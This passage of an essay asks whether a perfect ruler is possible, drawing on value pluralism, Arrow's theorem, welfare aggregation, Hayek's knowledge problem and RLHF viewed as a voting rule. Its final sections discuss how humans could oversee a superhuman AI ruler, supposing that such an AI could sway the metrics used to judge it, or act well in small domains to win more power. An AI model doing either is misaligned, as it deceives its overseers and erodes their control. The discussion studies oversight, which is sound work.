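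If every plausible way of reflecting would lead people to reject a policy, the ruler has good reason to reject it, just as a ruler can reject policy C without knowing the correct weights. Where the ways of reflecting disagree, several policies may be maximal and none optimal. Carlsmith thinks that people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers but must decide for themselves what to care about. Yudkowsky had already accepted that different starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and did not much mind as long as the result was a nice place to live. That attitude is reasonable for someone who wants a good government, but it gives up on a uniquely best one.

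### Would reflection make people agree?

All this would matter less if every sensible way of reflecting led to the same values. The economist Jakub Growiec argued in 2026 that humanity's extrapolated volition probably exists, although nobody can fully know it. On this view, a standard for a perfect ruler exists, but no ruler could be sure of meeting it. That would answer someone who rejects the standard merely because people can't fully know it. But Carlsmith suspects that "what we would want on reflection" may pick out many answers, in which case there is no single answer to discover.

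Forethought examines the prospects for agreement in its *Better Futures* series. There is some reason for hope. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may simply expect different consequences, in which case better evidence could bring them together. People with very different outlooks also already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable.

But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what they are for. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters and a person who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both pay for hospitals. With much more advanced technology, the first may want to put everyone into a state of undifferentiated bliss that the second considers worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place will still be near each other after ten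 metres, whichever way they walk, but after a hundred miles even slightly different directions will leave them far apart.

Past moral progress is also weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Most people now condemn slavery, but they judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to them to have moved in the right direction. Some agreement came from pressure rather than reflection. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after a long campaign by the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

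If moral realism is true, there are moral truths that people could converge on through reflection, but Forethought doubts that they would act on what they found. They might accept a moral truth without being moved by it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. Or, if moral beliefs do motivate people, they might avoid learning truths that would require them to give up too much.

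If subjectivism is true, what is right is closer to what people want, but we have less reason to expect them to want the same thing. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise happiness, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such unsettled details "free parameters". People's methods of reflection have free parameters too, such as how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition.

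How discouraging this is depends on how good the outcome has to be. Forethought asks whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could, and argues elsewhere in the series that only a narrow range of futures would. People can disagree about the ideal use of a galaxy and still agree that a government should prevent famines. But if a ruler has to be perfect, even a small disagreement about the standard leaves the best policy undefined.

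If reflection would lead every powerful person to discover what was good and want to pursue it, the choice of ruler would matter much less. Even a global dictatorship might turn out well, and Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this. If reflection instead leads people to different values, the outcome depends on the dictator's starting values and how the dictator chooses to reflect. Subjects could then have reason to fear one candidate more than another, even if both were equally intelligent, honest and well informed.

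## Can one policy be best for people who disagree?

If reflection doesn't bring the citizens to agree, a ruler who wants to govern by their attitudes has to combine them somehow. Here is how three citizens might rank three policies:

| Citizen | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Cleo | Z | X | Y |

Among three citizens, Ada and Cleo prefer policy X to Y, Ada and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cleo prefer Z to X. Whichever policy the ruler adopts, two of the three prefer the same alternative. Each citizen's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet published this discovery in 1785. He also believed that all good things are in harmony, a view Berlin attacked.

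Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because whoever sets the order chooses the policy. If the first vote is between X and Y and the winner is then put against Z, Z wins. If the first vote is between Y and Z, X wins, and if it is between Z and X, Y wins.

Cycles need not be common. When three people each rank three policies, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences never form a cycle if the policies lie along a line, such as low, medium and high taxes, and everyone likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. If X, Y and Z were those three tax rates, Cleo would be the exception, because she likes both extremes better than the middle. But many political questions can't be reduced to a single line, and a perfect ruler would need a method that always worked.

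### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one aggregation rule, meaning a rule that turns many people's rankings or welfare levels into one social ranking or choice. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule based on rankings could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings the citizens have.
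- *Social ordering*: the rule always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one policy to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the social ranking of two policies depends only on how the citizens rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no citizen whose preference for one policy over another always prevails, whatever everyone else prefers.

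Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two policies to rank.

Condorcet's cycle helps to explain why. Call a group decisive if the social ranking follows it whenever all its members prefer one policy to another. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive. Now divide any decisive group into two parts, the reds and the blues:

1. Let the reds rank the policies X, Y, Z, the blues Y, Z, X, and everyone else Z, X, Y.
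2. The reds and blues all prefer Y to Z, so Y must come above Z.
3. If X also comes above Z, the reds have prevailed on that pair against everybody else.
4. If X does not come above Z, then Y must come above X, and the blues have prevailed on that pair against everybody else.

By independence, this victory can't depend on where anyone ranked the remaining policy. It also extends to other pairs. Suppose the reds can put X above Z against all opposition. When they rank the policies X, Z, Y and everyone else puts Z at the top, X comes above Z because the reds prevail, and Z comes above Y because everyone agrees. So X comes above Y, even if everyone but the reds prefers Y to X. Similar steps show that the reds prevail on every pair, so they are decisive on their own. Every decisive group of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeated division ends with a single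 person, the dictator.

Real voting methods avoid this result by breaking at least one condition. The Borda count gives each policy one point for every policy that a citizen ranks below it. In the cycle, X, Y and Z get three points each. If Ada swaps X and Y in her ranking, Y has four points, Z three and X two. Z has moved ahead of X although nobody has changed their mind about those two, so the Borda count breaks independence. Its defenders can reply that the number of policies someone places between X and Z is some evidence of how strongly they feel, but it is weak evidence because that number also depends on which other policies are on the list.

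Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking does not help much either. Allan Gibbard showed that if ties need not be consistent but the other conditions stay, every remaining rule gives each member of some group a veto. The rule ranks one policy above another if everyone in the group prefers it, but not if any member prefers the other. X, Y and Z tie for best if the group includes all the citizens. A policy that made Ada a billionaire and starved everyone else would also tie for best, provided she liked it most.

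### A ruler who reads every mind

Arrow's "dictator" need not be powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. The two of them form a majority, so Zelig is always on the winning side, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense.

A real despot may not be a dictator in this sense, because Arrow's condition concerns the citizens whose rankings the rule combines. The theorem still applies to a benevolent queen who wants to serve those citizens. Even if she holds no elections and reads everybody's mind without error, she must combine many rankings into one. If she ignores the rankings and follows her own idea of the good, the theorem no longer applies, but she may impose a policy that every citizen likes less than some other policy.

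The queen might object that she already knows what her subjects want, so she doesn't need a rule for preferences they don't have. The economist Ian Little made a related objection in 1952, when he denied that a change in people's tastes should change the social ranking in any particular way. Arrow's proof needs some such link between the social rankings for different sets of tastes. But the queen still has to choose in the case she faces. Ada, Ben and Cleo occupy symmetrical positions in the cycle, so their rankings give her no reason to choose X over Y or Z.

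### Liberty against unanimity

Amartya Sen challenged weak Pareto, which Arrow had called "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) showed that it can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty.

In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd man share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most enjoy making the prude read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

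A liberal ruler lets each man decide whether to read the book himself or leave it unread. The prude would leave it unread, so the ruler ranks "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". The lewd man would read it, so the ruler ranks "the lewd man reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. Under weak Pareto, the rule that an option everyone prefers must rank higher, "the prude reads it" therefore ranks above "the lewd man reads it", which completes a cycle. If each man decides about his own reading, the lewd man reads the book, even though both men would have preferred that the prude read it.

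The two men could make a deal in which the prude agrees to read the book. Then both get what they prefer, and neither has lost a right against his will. But the prude would have good reason to skip pages, and enforcing the deal would mean monitoring his private reading, which would be odd for a liberal government. The ruler could instead disregard preferences about other people's private lives, which means giving up weak Pareto in such cases. I think most liberals would accept that, but the ruler would then be judging which of the citizens' wishes deserve to count, instead of just combining them.

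### Comparing people's welfare

Rankings leave out how much is at stake for each person. Ada may only slightly prefer X to Z, while Z would save Ben's home. Arrow excluded such information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Yet people compare welfare all the time. A parent with one painkiller gives it to the child with the broken arm, not the one with the grazed knee. Sen extended Arrow's framework to include such comparisons, which allow a ruler to satisfy versions of Arrow's other conditions.

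In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up welfare. He assumed that the citizens and the ruler all choose consistently between gambles, as the theory of expected utility requires, and that the ruler is indifferent between two options whenever every citizen is. He proved that the ruler must then rank policies by a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities. The proof doesn't determine the weights, so treating people equally still requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Sen objected that a number describing how someone chooses between gambles may not measure how well her life goes. Peter Diamond questioned whether the ruler should follow expected utility theory. If two patients need one kidney and would benefit equally, the expected sum is the same whether the ruler picks one of them outright or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin is fairer.

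Even a ruler who could measure welfare exactly would have to decide what to do with the measurements. Here are three policies and the welfare each would give the citizens:

| Policy | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Product | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 8 | 1 | **21** | 96 | 1 |
| Q | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | **224** | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

A ruler who maximises the sum chooses P. One who maximises the product chooses Q, and one who looks only at the worst-off person chooses R.

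Each rule has a reasonable defence and an awkward consequence. The sum counts each unit of welfare equally, whoever receives it, but it allows Cleo's misery because Ada and Ben together gain slightly more than she loses. Looking only at the worst-off protects Cleo, but it would also rank R above a policy that gave Ada and Ben 1,000 each and Cleo 4.9. The product favours balance without ignoring anyone, but its ranking depends on which level of welfare counts as zero. If the ruler added ten to every figure in the table, P would have the highest product instead of Q.

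All three rules exclude a policy that would give the citizens 7, 6 and 3, because everybody would be better off under Q. But they leave the ruler with three candidate policies, and the ruler cannot choose between them by learning more about welfare. If moral realism is true, one of the rules may be correct, and a perfect ruler would know which. Otherwise the ruler could ask the citizens to choose a rule. If they voted out of self-interest, Ada and Ben would choose the sum and Cleo would choose to protect the worst-off. The sum would win by two votes to one, but that would settle the question only if a majority vote is the right way to choose.

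### An AI that learned from votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained an AI system to share out money in whatever way would win the most votes.

The participants played an online game in groups of four. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same number, between two and ten. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule divided it among them. After playing ten rounds under each of two rules, the players voted on which to use in a final set of rounds, with real money at stake.

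The team first trained neural networks to imitate the behaviour of earlier players. The AI then practised on these simulated players, adjusting its rule to win more of their votes. Finally, new human players compared its rule with several others:

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
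| Decisions by trained human referees | 62.4% |

The AI's rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped poorer players. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Another version of the AI trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. It paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. 57.2% of the human players preferred the original rule.

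Majorities favoured one rule over each rival, whereas in a Condorcet cycle no rule would beat all the others. The game made this easier, since exploiting the rich player shrank the fund. If four people had to divide a fixed sum, three could always vote to split the fourth person's share, and another majority could then overturn that division. The AI's rule had also beaten only a few rivals. When inequality was greatest, it won 47.4% of votes against shares based on the fraction contributed, so neither rule was reliably preferred. Even a clear victory leaves some people worse off in their own view. A third of the players who compared the AI's rule with equal shares voted for equal shares.

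Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let a majority dominate a minority, and they deny that their results support "AI government". The players were online recruits in Britain and the United States who could earn up to £8. Chance alone made some of them richer, whereas real taxpayers often believe they have earned their money, which might change how they vote. Players didn't know whether a human or a machine was dividing the fund.

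Later researchers have given such systems other aims. In Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, the AI maximised the players' total return instead of their votes. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to promote cooperation by recommending which players should interact. Its groups ended with a cooperation rate of 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections stayed fixed. An earlier system, the "AI Economist", set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep mechanism design* that it set tax rates above 50% for every income level and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Votes, total return, cooperation, and productivity multiplied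 by equality are different standards of success, and in each case the researchers chose the standard before training the AI.

Tacchetti and colleagues also describe a version of the voting method that starts from a random rule and improves it through repeated rounds with new players. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. But they warn that participants who know their behaviour will shape the rule may misrepresent what they want, and that counting votes leaves out deliberation. Tessler and colleagues built an AI mediator that addresses the lack of deliberation by drafting a statement of a group's position and revising it after members criticise it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the mediator still combines participants' rankings of different statements, so it also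 needs an aggregation rule.

### The voting rule inside a chatbot

Companies that train chatbots face the same problem on a larger scale. In a common method, people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A "reward model" learns to score responses in a way that predicts these choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats disagreement as noise around a single right answer. When people do want different things, the training procedure works as a rule for combining their preferences, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls a "hidden ballot box".

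With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the standard method ranks responses in the same order as a form of the Borda count, an old voting rule. It therefore tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

It also inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to the list of options. Suppose 60 people prefer response A and 40 prefer response B, so A wins. If a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B is added and everyone ranks it just below B, A gets two points from each of its 60 supporters, for a total of 120. B gets one point from each of those 60 people and two from each of its own 40 supporters, for a total of 140. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models easily produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the problem could arise without anyone intending it.

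Actual reward models can also break weak Pareto. They score responses by features that many responses share, so they can score responses nobody has compared. But adjusting the scores to fit most comparisons can make one response score lower than another even though everyone prefers it. Halpern and colleagues credit this result to Ge and colleagues for a simple kind of model, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended it to more complex ones in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The proofs show that this failure can occur, but not how often it does.

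Comparisons also reveal little about how much people care. If half the population prefers one response and half prefers the other, everyone may be almost indifferent, or both groups may feel strongly. One comparison from each person isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person would be enough to recover the pattern of preferences, and the time people take to answer may also help. The possible loss of welfare from relying on comparisons grows as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks a response might prefer it slightly or enormously, while someone who picks it only 51% of the time probably has a weak preference.

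A ruler can deal with cycles by choosing at random. A "maximal lottery" gives each policy a probability so that no other choice, random or not, would beat the lottery on average in majority comparisons. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, it gives X, Y and Z a one-in-three chance each. Halpern and colleagues report that such lotteries achieve the best possible guarantee against losing welfare when each person makes only one comparison. The lottery treats the three citizens fairly before the draw, but afterwards the ruler has to carry out one policy, and two of the citizens will still prefer another.

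### Who wrote the list?

Arrow's problem begins once someone has chosen which policies to rank and whose rankings to use. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that much of what matters is decided before that point. A system can represent everybody's preferences faithfully and still force them into categories that few would have chosen. He calls this "ontological flattening" when the categories erase a real dispute and the people affected can't challenge them.

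His examples come from three projects on city streets and public spaces. In one, participants suggested 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 image comparisons and used majority votes to turn them into simple preferences for training an image generator. People preferred the new images more often than the old ones, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that two designs were equally good, that they were good in different ways, or that a picture didn't show enough to judge.

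Another project used a model to predict from photographs how inclusive a street was. Residents had connected inclusiveness with acceptance and belonging as well as access, but the model could shift attention towards how a street looked. A ruler who maximised the model's scores might plant trees on a street where some residents still felt unwelcome. Averaging the residents' ratings differently would not correct this, because the ratings the model could use already left out part of what residents meant by inclusiveness.

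The objection applies to the other cases too. The players in the DeepMind game could vote on how to divide the fund, but not on who should start with ten coins. Adding the paraphrase of B to the list was enough to change the winner.

But letting people challenge the categories does not remove the need for an aggregation rule. If half the residents think "safety" should include feeling safe from the police and half do not, somebody has to decide what the survey will ask. Mushkani accepts that public decisions have to be made and allows simplification if its scope is limited, the reasons and disagreements are recorded, and the people affected can appeal or seek changes. He also thinks some ways of describing the world should be excluded, such as a notion of safety that treats marginalised people's presence as a danger. These demands are sensible, but his evidence that they would improve decisions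 is thin. The three projects, which he presents as illustrations rather than proof, were his own or ones he had worked on.

A perfect ruler could avoid part of the problem by considering every possible policy, so that nobody's choice of a shortlist affected the result. This would not be enough for the Borda count, because the full list would contain endless minor variations on some policies and few on others, and the ruler would have to keep these from distorting the scores. Procaccia and colleagues have proved that a weighted version of the chatbot training method can do this by giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The method needs a measure of how similar any two responses are, so a ruler who used it would need such a measure for policies. Citizens who disagreed about what mattered in a policy would also disagree about which policies were nearly the same.

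## Could any ruler know enough, and could the ruled tell?

Even if a best way to govern exists, despite the problems with plural values, conflicting attitudes and voting rules, a perfect ruler would have to find it. In Plato's *Statesman* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), a visitor called the Stranger argues that someone with real knowledge of government would do better than any law.

A law gives everyone the same instructions, but people and their actions differ, and human life is always changing. The Stranger compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when somebody has thought of something better. Athletics trainers set one routine for a whole class because they can't work out what suits each body. Lawmakers have to generalize in the same way, since nobody could sit beside every person for life and tell each one what to do.

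A doctor who goes abroad may leave written instructions for his patients. If he comes home early and finds that the weather has changed, it would be ridiculous for him to insist on the old instructions just because he had written them down. In the Stranger's view, an expert ruler should be equally free to depart from the laws.

Plato still tells cities without such an expert to keep to their laws, as he does in the *Laws*, but here he first makes this sound absurd. The Stranger imagines an assembly that votes on rules for treating the sick and steering ships, officials chosen by lot to apply them, and courts that punish anyone who looks further into medicine or navigation. Both arts would die out, but it would be worse still if an official who knew no medicine broke the rules for money or to please a friend. The laws at least draw on long experience, whereas this official copies the expert's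 freedom without the expert's knowledge. Plato calls a ruler who does the same, out of desire and ignorance, a tyrant.

The expert's advantage over the law is knowing particular cases. Plato writes as if the main obstacle to using this knowledge were time, because nobody can sit beside everyone. A more recent objection is that even a ruler with enough time wouldn't know what to say.

### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

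The economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy, because no planner could know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he accepted that if a planner knew every resource, every technique and everything people wanted, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But this knowledge is spread among millions of people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradictory.

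Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty. These facts are useful but soon out of date, and they don't show up in statistics, because a statistician has to count together things that differ in quality and location. A ministry's figures might show 10,000 spare lorry tyres without showing that half of them are on an island where they aren't needed.

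People can't put some of what they know into words. A baker may feel that dough needs another ten minutes but not know how to write down what she felt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on regulating AI, counts this unspoken knowledge among the most valuable in society.

Other facts do not exist until people make their choices. If a ruler predicts a shortage of nurses and announces it, more students may train as nurses, which would make the prediction false. The ruler can try to allow for this, but the students may also be trying to guess what the ruler will do.

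Hayek thought prices let people use knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without hearing about the mine. He did not claim that manufacturers adjust perfectly. He even said it was "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the scattered information could reach the same solution.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) presents Hayek as holding that the nature of knowledge makes decentralisation necessary. That is true for rulers who depend on other people to tell them things, but not for an omniscient god, who would already know about the steamer, the tyres and the dough.

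### Can a computer do the planning?

Hayek was taking part in the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, so planners could not sensibly compare different ways of producing something. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when there was a shortage and lowering them when there was a surplus. In an essay published in 1967, Lange added that a computer could now solve the equations for those prices in less than a second.

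A tiny economy shows what he meant. Suppose it produces only steel and electricity. Each unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, each unit of electricity takes a fifth of a unit of steel, and households want 80 units of steel and 50 of electricity. If *s* and *e* are the total amounts to produce, then:

- *s* = 0.2*e* + 80
- *e* = 0.5*s* + 50

The solution is 100 units of each. A computer can solve the same problem for thousands of industries, but somebody has to supply the four numbers on the right. The half is an average over many steelworks, some of which may have changed their methods since the last survey, and the 80 is a guess about what people will want. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) is sympathetic to planning and treats the computing problem as solved, but it calls Hayek's argument about knowledge "still very valid", because the planner "would not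 know what to compute".

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a simulation in which a planner competed with two kinds of market in invented economies of 150 industries. The score combined failures such as unmet needs, inequality and corruption, so lower was better. In five test economies the planner averaged 0.11, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with more sophisticated trading. The simulation fairly limited the planner to error-prone information about demand, but gave it the whole table of what each industry needed from the others, which the simulated firms did not use. In a typical economy about 41% of industries had no firm at all, and the program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws and says the results do not show that planning is superior. The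 simulation also could not test whether planners or markets are better at discovering new products, because nobody in it could invent one.

Artificial intelligence might help planners with knowledge as well as arithmetic. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it weakens Hayek's case by turning unspoken local knowledge into data and by letting one decision-maker process far more of it. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters already used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's head office can now learn from sales records what only a local shopkeeper used to know.

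Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has a headquarters and two local managers. Let α be the fraction of the value of a manager's extra effort that would remain if she worked without headquarters, and let λ be the factor by which the value of her effort is multiplied when headquarters coordinates both businesses. Central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For example, if α is one half, coordination has to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable to guarantee this. If headquarters can keep track of only one business, the threshold doubles to five, so extra processing power strengthens the case for central ownership.

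All this assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge. If it can't, local ownership is better in the model however large λ is, and extra processing power makes no difference. A café manager also has more reason to find out what the neighbourhood likes to eat if she owns the café. If she loses it to headquarters, she may never learn this, leaving headquarters with no such knowledge to collect.

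Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make central control more efficient overall, but they note that AI systems do worse on rare cases and unusual tastes, that nobody can foresee every contingency, and that a distant controller is sometimes too slow, as with a rover on Mars. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that AI can also give local decision-makers knowledge that only the center used to have. A restaurant owner with a good AI system could forecast demand as well as a chain does, and leave the chain. He also doubts that a model of a firm supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. Another reason for doubt is that a ruler who planned everything would lack two sources of correction that Walmart has: it buys goods at prices that other people's choices helped to set, and it loses customers when it makes mistakes.

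### What more computing power leaves unsolved

*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where the information for a collective decision is held from where the decision is computed, which helps to divide Hayek's argument into two parts. The information is almost always spread among many people, but the computation can happen in one place or in many. In an auction, for example, only the bidders know what they would pay, but a single auctioneer works out who wins.

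More computing power deals with the second part: if the information is available, the size of the calculation is no longer a good reason to think a ruler couldn't do it. Better sensors and AI models also help collect the information, though Hayek thought the fleeting facts he had in mind couldn't be collected. *Law Proofing the Future* describes the knowledge problem as a challenge "not of technology, but of epistemology", but technology has clearly made some of it easier.

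A ruler learns less when people have reasons to hide what they know. A factory manager who expects a high target may understate what the factory can produce. Some rules remove this temptation. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, someone who would pay £500 for a painting gains nothing by bidding less. If the next bid is £400, she pays £400 whether she bids £500 or £450, and if she bids £350 she loses the painting. But the rule works only if she knows what the painting is worth to her, and a ruler would need a similar rule for every question on which people might mislead it.

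A perfect ruler might respond by planning very little. Hayek himself says a planner would have to find a way to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", and a ruler with the final say can choose to leave prices and bakers alone. His argument is much stronger against a ruler who decides everything than against one who knows when to delegate. But a ruler who delegates still has to notice when local decisions are doing harm, such as when each factory on a river saves money by polluting it.

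### Seeing more and judging better

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, denies that knowing everything that could be known would qualify a ruler to govern. He thinks Plato's philosopher-king, Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and Hayek's central planner all rest on the premise that whoever knows more governs better, and that some people now apply that premise to AI.

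Takahashi begins by arguing that observations do not determine what to look for in them. In the same public controversy, one person sees a safety risk, another a civil-rights issue and a third an economic opportunity. More observations won't determine which of these matters most, or which mistakes would be worst. Any way of reasoning makes some errors easy to notice and others hard, and Takahashi thinks societies correct themselves because different people notice different errors.

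He gives three reasons not to conclude that an AI that sees more also judges better. Its training determines what it notices, so it sees more only where its designers equipped it to. Its findings have not gone through the laws, institutions and customs by which societies decide which errors to act on. And if it governed, people could not audit its judgements, so correcting it would be left to its developers and operators.

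Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Training also shapes what human judges notice, and AI may become easier to audit. Plato would add that his expert knows both what is happening and what is just, so he never inferred good judgement from knowledge of events alone. On purely factual questions, such as which dam is about to burst, a ruler who sees more will usually judge better. Takahashi's argument is strongest where people must decide how much a harm matters, since there may be no fact that settles it.

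### Would anyone recognise a perfect ruler?

Hayek noted that relying on experts only shifts the difficulty to choosing them. The Stranger in the *Statesman* thinks that cities would welcome an expert ruler but that, unlike beehives, they do not produce a king who plainly stands out in body and mind from birth. He also warns of pretenders who convince many people that they are statesmen. A city might therefore mistake a fraud for the expert and welcome him.

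The problem gets worse as the ruler gets wiser. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, and asks what happens to our ways of judging authority when they don't. He considers an AI system that is far more capable than any human institution and has power over a limited field, where humans are entitled to override it. He assumes it is at least trying to do its job.

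A track record seems the most promising test, because people can use it without understanding how the ruler thinks. A beginner who can't follow a grandmaster's moves can still see who wins, because a chess game ends within hours and both players agree on the result. Legislators judge central banks in much the same way, by checking whether inflation is near its target. People can't test a policy for the next two centuries this way, because no one who has to approve it will live to see the result.

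People also need to know what would have happened under a different ruler to read a record correctly. This is already hard to work out, and Easterly and Pennings could not distinguish most national leaders' effects on growth from zero. Rost adds that a very capable ruler would change the world so much that the comparison might become impossible. Such a ruler could also anticipate and influence the measures by which people judged it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflected what people cared about. This could happen without any plot. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that systems which only retrieve, summarise and draft for officials can shift control, because they affect what enters the record and what becomes the default.

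A track record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A ruler who ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every year would have a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one. If none occurred, the record would look the same as that of a ruler who had run no risk.

People might instead ask the ruler to explain itself. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that nobody could follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program called COMPAS to help assess whether offenders would reoffend, even though the developer kept its workings secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, since the program was a fairly simple statistical model. But if a ruler is better than us because it thinks in ways we can't, full disclosure won't help, and making it use only reasoning we can follow would remove its advantage.

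People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, and human doctors might likewise be able to test a ruler's cure without understanding how the ruler found it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) even suggests that people may one day be able to examine an AI system's reasoning more deeply than a human being's. But there is no quick check for a forecast about the year 2200. The same article warns of "values laundering", in which a system makes a choice between values look like a neutral calculation. An explanation may also convince people because the ruler is persuasive, not because it is sound, and those who can't follow the reasoning are badly placed to tell the difference.

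Agreement among experts would be reassuring only if they could assess the ruler's decisions and had reached their views independently. If human experts can assess every decision, the ruler isn't far ahead of them. If they can't, people might consult other superhuman advisers, but would then have to decide which to trust. Several advisers with the same training may share the same mistake, just as five thermometers from a faulty batch can all show the same wrong temperature. Even independent experts who agree on how many lives a policy would save in the next century might disagree about how much to sacrifice now to save them.

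A cautious city could start by putting the ruler in charge of the buses, since small decisions give quick results and people can reverse them. But it takes many successes to establish high reliability. A ruler who got one decision in 1,000 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of making 3,000 in a row without a mistake. Even a perfect record with buses would be little evidence of how well the ruler would make a different kind of decision, such as whether to allow the genetic modification of children. A ruler with bad intentions would also have good reason to run the buses well, to gain more power.

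Rost thinks that success in a small field would tend to enlarge the ruler's powers anyway. Legislatures might hand over one field after another because the last transfer went well, and a crisis might lead people to accept action outside the agreed limits. The limits would also be vague, since bus routes affect housing and housing affects schools. Even if each step were reasonable, the ruler could end up with powers nobody had tested it for.

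When one test of a ruler is weak, people can often rely on another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and replace her. Rost's main finding is that this no longer works when the gap in ability is wide enough, because people must be able to evaluate the ruler for themselves to follow an explanation, assess results or contest a decision. He considers the objection that he guaranteed this verdict by taking his standards from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. That shows that not every institution fails them, but not that they are the right standards for a being much wiser than us. Rost accepts that a theory based on outcomes alone might be more permissive.

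He suggests limiting such a ruler to fields where people can assess the outcomes. That would be sensible for buses, and perhaps for medicine. But people wanted a perfect ruler largely for irreversible decisions about humanity's future, whose outcomes would come too late to help them choose.

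## Would a perfect ruler have the right to rule?

Even if citizens were certain that a ruler was perfect, they could still ask why they had to obey it. Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from skill at ruling, and philosophers disagree about whether any amount of skill could create that right.

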